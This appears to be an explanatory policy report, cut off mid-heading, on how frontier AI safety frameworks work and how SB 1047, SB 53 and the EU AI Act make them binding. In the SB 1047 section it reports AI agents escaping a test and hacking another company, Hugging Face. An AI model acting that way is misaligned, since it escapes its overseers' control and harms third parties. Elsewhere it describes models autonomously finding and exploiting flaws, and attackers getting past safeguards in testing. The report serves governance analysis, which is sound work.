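# Mandatory Safety Frameworks for Catastrophic Risks from Frontier AI

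## How a frontier AI safety framework works, and how law can make it binding

A frontier AI safety framework is a company's written plan for keeping its highly capable AI models from contributing to a catastrophe. In it, the company names the disasters it is concerned about, describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous, and commits to tests, safeguards and conditions under which it will hold back a model. AI companies began publishing these plans voluntarily in 2023. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since created legal duties related to these plans, and as of late 2026 the debate is about how much further the law should go.

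### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering biology questions, so nobody can list in advance everything it might help with. Developers train a model by using computers to adjust its weights, the many numbers that determine its output, until it performs well on enormous amounts of text and other data.

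Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one addition or one multiplication. Lawmakers use the total as a stand-in for capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the two best-known thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale danger, if training took more than 10^25 operations. A 2023 US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10^26. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach the US threshold. Ten thousand such chips running continuously would reach it in just under four months and would pass the EU threshold in twelve days.

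Training compute is convenient because a developer can calculate it before the model exists, but it is a crude measure of danger. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how improvements increasingly come from what developers do after the initial training, such as refining a model for particular tasks or letting it compute for longer before it answers. Two models with the same training compute can therefore have quite different capabilities. Most of these laws use compute to determine which models the duties cover, and developers then have to use their own tests to identify which of those models are dangerous.

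### How a model could contribute to a catastrophe

A model can cause harm by advising a person or by acting itself. Biological weapons show the danger of advice. Much of the science is public, but a lack of skill stops many of the people who might misuse it. They cannot tell good instructions from bad ones, or work out why a step has failed. A model that answers questions like a patient specialist could remove part of that obstacle. Advice is less dangerous for nuclear weapons, because a model cannot supply the fissile material. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the new laws, cites that barrier and the secrecy of the necessary knowledge. OpenAI builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats.

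In a cyberattack, the model may do the work itself. To shut down a water plant or part of a power grid, an attacker needs a flaw in the software that runs it, a program that exploits the flaw, and the persistence to move through the network one step at a time. By 2026, models could do much of this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts regularly grade AI companies, reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of "zero-day" flaws (ones unknown to the software's makers) across nearly every major operating system and browser. The model also wrote working exploits without human guidance, in some cases for less than 50 dollars a run.

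The two routes can combine. For example, OpenAI's highest tier for biological risk includes a model that, once connected to laboratory equipment, engineers or synthesizes a dangerous agent from start to finish without human intervention.

### The steps of a framework

Frameworks differ in vocabulary and strictness, but most follow the same order. The company first writes threat models, which are plausible accounts of how its AI could lead to mass harm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compares twelve published frameworks. The most common threat models were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could make all the other dangers arrive sooner.

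The next component is the capability threshold, the level of ability at which the company must take further measures. OpenAI's cyber tiers are an example. A tier 1 model offers roughly what public resources offer, or technical help with known methods. A tier 2 model lets a small organization attack on a larger scale, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. A tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human involvement, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction.

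Biological thresholds are usually based on uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do harm compared with the other resources that person has. The same model could look more or less dangerous depending on which baseline its testers pick for this comparison. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its threshold for novel weapons, suggests the best AI models of 2023.

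Then the company tests the model. Testers cannot stage a real attack, so they use proxies such as expert questions, simulated networks, and trials in which novices attempt a task with the model's help. Drawing out the model's full capabilities is called elicitation. A low score may mean only that elicitation was poor, so OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. Anthropic (2026) reports that in the first year of its policy, some of its evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, and one round finished three days late. Some of OpenAI's tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score on them does not establish that it has. The company then weighs other evidence, such as the work of outside experts, and in doubtful cases it has treated the threshold as crossed.

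Once a model crosses a threshold, the company must apply the safeguards its framework requires for that threshold. Developers use several layers of safeguards because each one can fail. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add classifiers (separate programs that scan questions and answers), restrict the riskiest functions to vetted users, and watch for misuse after release. They also protect the model's weights, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the other safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in *International AI Safety Report*, an update on safeguards, that skilled attackers given ten attempts still got past the defenses about half the time. If each attempt were independent, a success rate of only 7 percent per attempt would produce that result.

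Developers decide whether to release a model based on its residual risk, the danger that remains with the safeguards in place. OpenAI's rule is not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. When it deploys a model, it records why the risk is acceptable and which foreseeable changes would invalidate that judgment. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership can override it. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove that power. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development.

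After release, the company monitors the model for problems. Automated systems, employees, users and journalists may find signs of one, and staff sort these by severity, investigate them and fix any problems they confirm. If an event meets the legal definition of a reportable incident, the company notifies the authorities.

A threshold can also take effect long before release. In August 2026, after a few days of tests on an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the top level in its voluntary framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and monitored every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing. These precautions make sense for a model that can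 act, because the hazard begins inside the company when someone first gives the model tools.

### An invented example

Suppose a company, Alder, has finished training a model and wants to sell access to it. Alder's framework contains a cyber threshold, which a model crosses if it can break into a well-defended utility network without human help. To test for this, Alder has built twenty practice networks. It has decided in advance to treat the threshold as crossed if the model takes over two or more of them, and to consider it ruled out otherwise.

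In the first run, the model takes over one network, which is below the threshold. But the testers gave it only one attempt at each network and no specialist software, and Alder's framework requires a serious effort at elicitation. With better tools and ten attempts at each network, the model takes over six. Outside testers repeat the exercise and get five, so Alder treats the threshold as crossed.

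The framework now requires Alder to tighten the security of the model's weights and to show that its safeguards hold up against people who want to misuse the model. Alder hires attackers, who send the model 200 requests for help with a break-in. Before the safeguards, the model complies with 180. After Alder trains it to refuse, it still complies with 18, and a classifier catches 16 of those, leaving two in 200, or 1 percent. But a persistent attacker will try repeatedly, and over ten independent attempts the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^10, or nearly 10 percent. Alder therefore also suspends any account after three blocked requests.

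Alder's safety committee must now decide whether the remaining risk is "low", the term used in the framework. One member thinks 1 percent is plainly low. Another replies that the product will have millions of users and that a single successful attack on a real utility could be a disaster. They agree to release the model first to fifty vetted security firms and utilities, so that these organizations can find and fix their own flaws, and to delay general release until an improved classifier has been tested in a second round of attacks. Alder records its reasons and lists the events that would reopen the decision, such as someone publishing a reliable way around the safeguards.

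An outsider with access to the records could check much of this, such as whether Alder ran the second test and whether the model took over six networks. Whether the risk was "low" is a matter of judgment. Alder also chose the cutoff of two itself. If it had chosen ten, the same model with the same score would have gone on sale without any of the extra safeguards.

### The voluntary frameworks

METR introduced the idea of such plans in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI (2023) followed on December 18 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. That May, at a summit of governments and companies in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to write such plans by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later.

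METR's first comparison of these frameworks, in August 2024, covered those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025, METR (2025) listed twelve, adding Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, G42 and Naver. The number has not grown since. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how companies change these documents, also counted twelve developers in September 2026. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework at the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, and urged Mistral, the leading European company, to publish a full one. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes Mistral among the companies that made the Seoul promise and had not kept it.

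A company can also rewrite a voluntary plan whenever it likes. Anthropic's policy had reached its ninth version by July 2026. Before the third major rewrite, in February of that year, the policy committed Anthropic to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research center GovAI, cautiously sides with Anthropic, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not follow in practice. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute were harsher and described a "moving goalpost".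 The institute counts Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

Both readings support legal requirements. If competition makes unilateral promises too hard to keep, something has to bind the competitors as well. Anthropic concludes in its own policy that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are good enough.

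### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards, and how tightly a law binds depends partly on which it uses. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a rule. The legislature sets it in advance, drivers can read it on a sign, and the police need only measure a car's speed to tell whether the driver broke it. A requirement to drive carefully is a standard, which states an aim and leaves a judge to decide afterward whether the driver met it, given the road and the weather.

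The speed limit catches a driver who does 35 on an empty road at dawn, but not one who does 29 through fog outside a school. "Drive carefully" can cover the driver in the fog, but people can't be sure exactly what it requires until a court decides. Rules also become outdated when the thing they govern keeps changing, which is a serious objection to using them for AI. Alder's framework uses both approaches, with a cutoff of two networks that works like a speed limit and a promise to keep risk "low" that works like "drive carefully".

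### Four ways to bind a developer

Legislatures have four main forms to choose from, and they can combine them.

**A duty of reasonable care** requires the developer to take the precautions that a sensible developer would take in the circumstances. This is a standard in its purest form. After a disaster at a water plant, a court would ask whether Alder was careless to release the model with that 1 percent, given what it knew and what others in the industry were doing. A company cannot escape this duty by writing itself an easy plan. But the duty is harder for courts to apply to frontier developers than to drivers or doctors, because there are only a handful of developers to compare and their practices are only a few years old. California came close to this form in 2024 with SB 1047, but the governor vetoed the bill. In a later committee analysis, the California State Assembly described it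 as an attempt to prevent the catastrophic harms experts had warned of.

**A duty to publish a plan and follow it.** California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025. It requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a law firm's guide, emphasizes that the act creates no new liability for harms that AI systems cause and focuses on transparency and risk management. The act makes a company's own plan legally binding, so how strict the duty is depends on what the company wrote. The state has a clear case if Alder skips a second test that its plan calls for, but very little ground to object if the plan openly sets the cutoff at ten networks instead of two.

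The EU gives developers less discretion. Developers may sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Developers still write their own plans, but officials help decide what the plans must contain.

Legal requirements have already changed how companies write their frameworks. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 expressly to satisfy California and EU law, and it keeps the older Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond current law. Anthropic also addresses legal requirements in separate documents. The framework a company must legally follow may therefore be narrower than the one the public knows.

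**Compliance with standards that the state writes.** Under this approach, the government would set both Alder's cutoff and the safeguards that go with it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) offers support for this approach, arguing that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification, and that one company's protections do less good if its rivals do not adopt comparable ones. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US federal proposal, would give government agencies six months to publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, modeled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The agencies may not know enough to write good standards. Even Anthropic, which has direct access to its own models, says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that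 a model has crossed a threshold.

**Approval before release.** Under this form, the developer may not release a model until an authority has agreed, much as a drug company must wait for a regulator. Alder would have to persuade an official that its 1 percent was acceptable, whereas under the other forms it decides for itself and answers for the decision later. No American statute requires such approval for AI models. Under an executive order of June 2, 2026, the government asks developers for access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners. According to a summary on Mondaq, the order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, published the objection that a voluntary scheme cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound".

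Ten days after the order, the US government came closer to licensing by using export controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's account, describes a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a license before it gave any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos requirement on June 26 and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), withdrew the whole directive on June 30. The voluntary review continued. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the review a "de facto" licensing system whose terms the public cannot read. The White House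 completed its testing framework in August but, two months later, had still not released it or made clear which models it covers.

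## 2024: California's vetoed bill and the duty of reasonable care

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan. It would also have imposed a duty of reasonable care, requiring them to take sensible precautions against catastrophe whatever the plan contained. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. According to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 on August 28 and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

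### What the final bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned another company's covered model, or trained it further on additional data, would have become the developer of a new covered model if the tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the compute figures every year, while the dollar figures would have changed only with inflation. An analysis for a June hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), put the compute threshold at roughly ten times what any existing model had used, so the bill was aimed at the next generation of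 models.

Many of the duties began before training. The developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse and write a "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a safety framework. The protocol had to describe the tests for dangerous capabilities, how those tests allowed for later changes to the model, and how the developer could amend the protocol. Its requirements had to be objective and detailed enough for an outsider to check easily whether the developer had met them. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request.

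The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model's training and turning off every copy under the developer's control. Opponents called this a kill switch. The protocol had to state when the developer would carry out a shutdown.

The bill required the developer to assess, before release, whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", broadly mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The developer also had to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It did not need official approval to release the model, but if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release the model or use it internally for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

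From 2026, the bill would have required an independent auditor to check each developer's compliance every year and a senior executive to sign an annual compliance statement. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. The bill would have protected employees and contractors from retaliation for taking concerns to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, even about models too small for the rest of the bill to cover. Companies would also have had to offer an anonymous internal channel and send anyone who used it a monthly update on the investigation.

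The bill capped the penalty for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and the penalty for later violations at 30 percent. For a model just over the $100 million line, those caps were about $10 million and $30 million. The state could collect penalties only if the violation had caused death, injury, or the loss of or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. But the attorney general could seek an injunction for any violation.

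### What "reasonable care" would have meant

The bill did not define reasonable care, but it listed four considerations that a court should treat as "relevant but not conclusive": the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with protocols for similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks.

Suppose Alder, the invented company from the previous section, had set its cutoff at ten practice networks instead of two and then followed its plan exactly. Alder would do well on faithfulness, but a court could still find it careless because the plan was poor or because its rivals used a cutoff of two. If every developer had chosen ten, the court would have to judge the plan's quality without a better plan to compare it with.

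### How the drafts changed

Early versions of the bill contained a "limited duty exemption", which let a developer avoid most of the bill's requirements by certifying, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The Assembly committee agreed in June and removed the exemption, so that every developer of a covered model would have to assess its risks. The committee also replaced a requirement to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model with a clear prohibition, because it had consulted a dictionary and concluded that "refrain" arguably required companies only to try not to release one.

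The larger changes came on August 15, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed an amended bill. The table compares the June draft, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it, with the final text.

| | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty | "Reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk |
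| State body | A Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | A nine-member board, with the work moved to an existing agency |
| Audits | From 2028, a certificate from an accredited auditor before release | From 2026, a yearly audit, with no certificate needed for release |
| Civil penalties | Based on development cost without labor, with no harm required | Based on computing cost, only after harm or an imminent threat |
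| Fine-tuned models | A new covered model at 3 × 10^25 operations | The same, if the tuning also cost more than $10 million |
| Prices | Uniform public prices for access to models and computing | No rule |

Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reports that the August version of the bill replaced criminal penalties for lying to the authorities with civil ones.

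Much of this followed a July 23 letter in which Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if the legislature rewrote it. The company objected mainly to the draft's "pre-harm enforcement", which would have let the state sue a developer for large penalties because its plan fell short of official expectations, even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic thought officials might well be mistaken about which precautions work. It noted that its own leaders had spent months on the company's safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

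Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Companies would have to publish a safety plan, but the state would not prescribe its contents. Before any harm, the state could act only against a company that failed to produce, publish or follow a plan, lied about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a company whose inadequate plan had materially contributed to it would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

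The legislature adopted part of this. The new limit on penalties addressed much of the complaint about lawsuits before harm, but the bill kept the power to seek injunctions. The legislature also removed the Frontier Model Division, which would have accredited auditors, reviewed companies' certifications and advised the attorney general on violations. Anthropic had objected that the division's mandate was vague and that its staff would have no experience of building frontier models. The change was smaller than it might seem, because under the final text the Government Operations Agency would have written binding rules for audits and nonbinding guidance on preventing harm, both subject to the board's approval.

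The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" shifted the bill's focus from the model to the developer's conduct. In the June draft, the protocol had to name tests that would be *sufficient* to give reasonable assurance. A developer that used the best tests available and remained unsure could fail that requirement, even though it might well have taken reasonable care. The sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* gives a simpler reason for the change, which is that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing tort liability, the law under which people sue over injuries. But the amended bill still banned releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, and that ban depended on the risk itself. A careful developer that was still in doubt would have had to hold the model back or release it and chance a court later finding the risk unreasonable.

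In a second letter, on August 21, Anthropic (2024) called the bill "substantially improved" and said its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, saw the greatest benefit in making companies adopt plans and be honest about them, since nothing then stopped a developer from misleading the public about its tests. He still worried about injunctions, and about auditors having to measure something as open-ended as reasonable care. The legislature had also rejected several of Anthropic's requests, including one for 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours, which the company wanted because a short deadline could distract the people dealing with the incident. SB 53 adopted the 15-day period a year later.

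### The arguments over the bill

Opponents said that a developer cannot foresee what strangers will do with its model. The California Chamber of Commerce, in comments the Assembly committee quoted, wanted liability to fall on "the user who intended to do harm". Even after the August amendments, NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, and its allies told Newsom in a joint letter that the bill's fundamental flaw was that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse.

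Anthropic gave the best answer to this in its July letter. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, nobody should blame the manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent it. But an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate potentially catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them. This duty does not require them to foresee every misuse. By 2024, developers were already testing whether their models could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, so they could not easily claim that those uses were unforeseeable.

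The answer is weaker for open models, whose weights anyone can download and change. Representative Zoe Lofgren warned in an August 7 letter to Wiener that developers would stop releasing such models if they were held responsible for what others did with them (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Smaller companies, which depend on these models, would then lose access.

In June, the Assembly committee had already doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across the full range of fine-tuning for which the bill held it responsible. The original developer stayed responsible for a modified copy until someone else's fine-tuning reached 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the compute that made a model covered in the first place. Much less fine-tuning can change how a model behaves. OpenAI's own guidance suggested that changes began at about 200,000 tokens, or small pieces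 of text. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many, according to leaked figures that the committee considered roughly right.

The final bill required developers only to take reasonable care, which is easier than guaranteeing safety, but their tests still had to account for later modifications. The August amendments left the scope of the duty unclear. Read literally, the final definition of a "covered model derivative" included a fine-tuned copy only if the tuning cost more than $10 million, which would leave out the cheap changes that worried the committee. This looks like a drafting error that a court would probably have had to resolve.

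Lofgren's argument about the kill switch was weaker. She said that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off at any time. By then, the June amendments had limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled, so it did not cover copies that others had downloaded. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can turn it off with or without such a law, as Anthropic did with two of its models in June 2026.

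Lofgren's other main objection was that the science was not ready. The bill required developers to consider guidance from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, but she argued that much of this guidance did not exist and that no standardized tests could show with confidence whether a model might cause a critical harm. OpenAI complained that the bill would create an uncertain legal environment, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the bill's requirements premature.

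Supporters replied that everyone already has a legal duty to take reasonable care. Such a standard can also work before the technical rules are settled, because it requires more as knowledge improves. Supporters argued that legislators might never act if they had to wait for complete standards.

This reply shows that the duty was familiar, but not that a developer could easily have known what it required, since the industry had few settled practices against which a court could judge its conduct. The reply also understates what the bill would have added. A negligence suit normally requires an injured person, and a court may hesitate to hold a company liable for a crime that someone else committed with its product. SB 1047 would have made clear that developers owed a duty in such cases and let the state sue before anyone was hurt.

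Eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom on August 15 to ask for a veto. They were Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called this a rare move into state politics. Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the speaker of the Assembly that the amendments had improved the bill but not enough. They described AI safety as "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and said that federal controls on the physical tools for making weapons would do more good. They added that a California law could not stop someone in another state from releasing an open model that Californians could then download. But they supported the whistleblower protection and the new public reporting requirements.

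In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, replied to the eight members of Congress and to Nancy Pelosi, who had also criticized the bill. Gandhi found it surprising that members of a gridlocked Congress would obstruct progress in a state. Anthropic accepted that national security might in theory belong with the federal government, but doubted that Congress would act in time. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential AI researchers, among the bill's backers.

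### Newsom's veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He did not criticize the duty of reasonable care or call the bill vague. He also rejected two arguments that opponents had often made, saying that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that a California-only law "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

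Newsom argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used that system in a high-risk setting or for important decisions. He wrote that any new law should rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

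The point about small models has some merit. Starting in 2027, the Government Operations Agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but it could not have changed the $100 million minimum. The Assembly committee also noted that if training a dangerous model came to cost less than that, the legislature might have to pass another law.

The complaint about basic functions is less convincing. It makes sense for a harm such as discrimination, which depends on whether someone uses a model to choose tenants or employees. But the same general-purpose model can summarize a meeting for one user and help another attack a power grid, and the developer doesn't know in advance who will use it. The bill therefore attached its duties to the model. Those duties concerned only the most severe harms, so a developer would not have broken the law if its model summarized meetings poorly.

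Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. Newsom announced at the same time that a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, would help the state develop "workable guardrails". The following year he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which has no mandatory audits, no shutdown requirement and no general duty of reasonable care.

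### Wiener's view in September 2026

The argument revived after OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a test in the summer of 2026 and hacked another company, Hugging Face. A state official said the incident fell below the reporting threshold in SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener, several AI safety experts and a former OpenAI employee now thought abandoning the stronger bill was a mistake. Wiener told Mission Local that critics had dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers", but "we were right, and the critics were wrong". He believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident.

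He may be right. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and a critical failure of the controls on a model. The incident fits both descriptions, but it also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, and OpenAI could have argued that breaking into one technology company did not make mass casualties or $500 million in damage more likely. The ban on dangerous releases would not have helped, because it exempted reasonable evaluation and the agents were being evaluated. The duties that began before training had no such exemption, so OpenAI would have needed a protocol, cybersecurity protections and a means of shutdown for any covered model it was testing.

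It is harder to say whether those duties would have prevented the hack. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the bill would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits and require companies to do more to guard against a loss of control. Yearly audits would have begun only months before the hack, and the state's binding rules for them were not due until January 2027.

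Newsom's office replied that the governor had signed SB 53, which it said was designed to be updated as threats changed. Lofgren and Khanna said they did not regret opposing the earlier bill, and Khanna still thought the federal government should do the regulating. Wiener won election to Congress in November. Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026) reports that he wants federal requirements for testing, audits and a kill switch, and a strong national regulator. He pointed to a bill by Khanna as a model for the regulator.

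## 2024 to 2025: The European Union's duties on systemic risk

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, the year Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Much of the Act regulates particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. One chapter regulates general-purpose models and places the heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". The term roughly means danger on a European scale from the capabilities of the most advanced models.

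These duties took effect on August 2, 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later, and developers have until August 2, 2027 to make older models comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. The EU amended the Act in 2026, but the law firm CMS describes the main obligations for general-purpose models as "generally unchanged" in its *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026).

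### Which models the duties cover

Under Article 51 of the Act, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". Benchmarks and other technical tests can establish this, but the Act also presumes it for any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can designate other general-purpose models whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A question-and-answer document from the Commission lists some of the criteria, including test results, the number of users and the tools a model can use.

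The Commission's power to designate models partly addresses Newsom's objection that a small, specialized model might be as dangerous as a large one. The Commission could designate a small general-purpose model, but not one that only designs proteins, however dangerous, because that model is not general-purpose.

Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the test or the developer learns that it will. A developer planning a large enough training run knows in advance that the model will qualify, so the two weeks may begin before training starts.

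The developer can argue in its notification to the Commission that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the duties apply. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the developer has to base its case on the model's capabilities, which suggests that good safeguards alone would not be enough. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The Act also requires the Commission to maintain a public list of models with systemic risk.

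The compute threshold may soon cover far more companies than expected. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the EU's safety code said in a statement published with the *Safety & Security Chapter* that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 developers would have these duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, give developers a fast way to contest it, or take capabilities into account. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but it was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026.

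### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 imposes four duties on the developer of a model with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model using standardized methods that reflect the state of the art, including attacks by testers;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks from the model's development, release or use;
- track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate;
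- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

These duties are mostly standards. The article does not specify how much cybersecurity is adequate or how small a risk must become before the developer may release the model, and it does not mention safety frameworks or capability thresholds. On its own, the text gives developers more guidance than a simple duty to take reasonable care would, because it requires them to test the model and report incidents, but it does not specify how much testing is enough.

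### What signing the code of practice does

On July 10, 2025, the Commission published a code of practice that gives more detail on the Act's requirements. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for those whose models pose systemic risk. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act.

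Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in Article 55 are binding. Developers may "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonized standard, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A developer that meets a harmonized standard is legally presumed to have fulfilled the duties it covers, but following the code creates no such presumption. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) therefore concludes that the code "cannot discharge a duty". In principle, the Commission could find that a company had followed the code but still broken the Act.

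A company that doesn't sign the code of practice can design its own approach, but it must persuade the Commission that the approach provides "alternative adequate means of compliance". In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

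By September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta declined to sign, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai were not on the list.

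The count of 21 is a poor measure of how many companies follow the safety chapter, because a company can sign the code without having a model over the threshold. Meta's refusal to sign changes how it must prove compliance but not its duties under Article 55.

### Writing the framework

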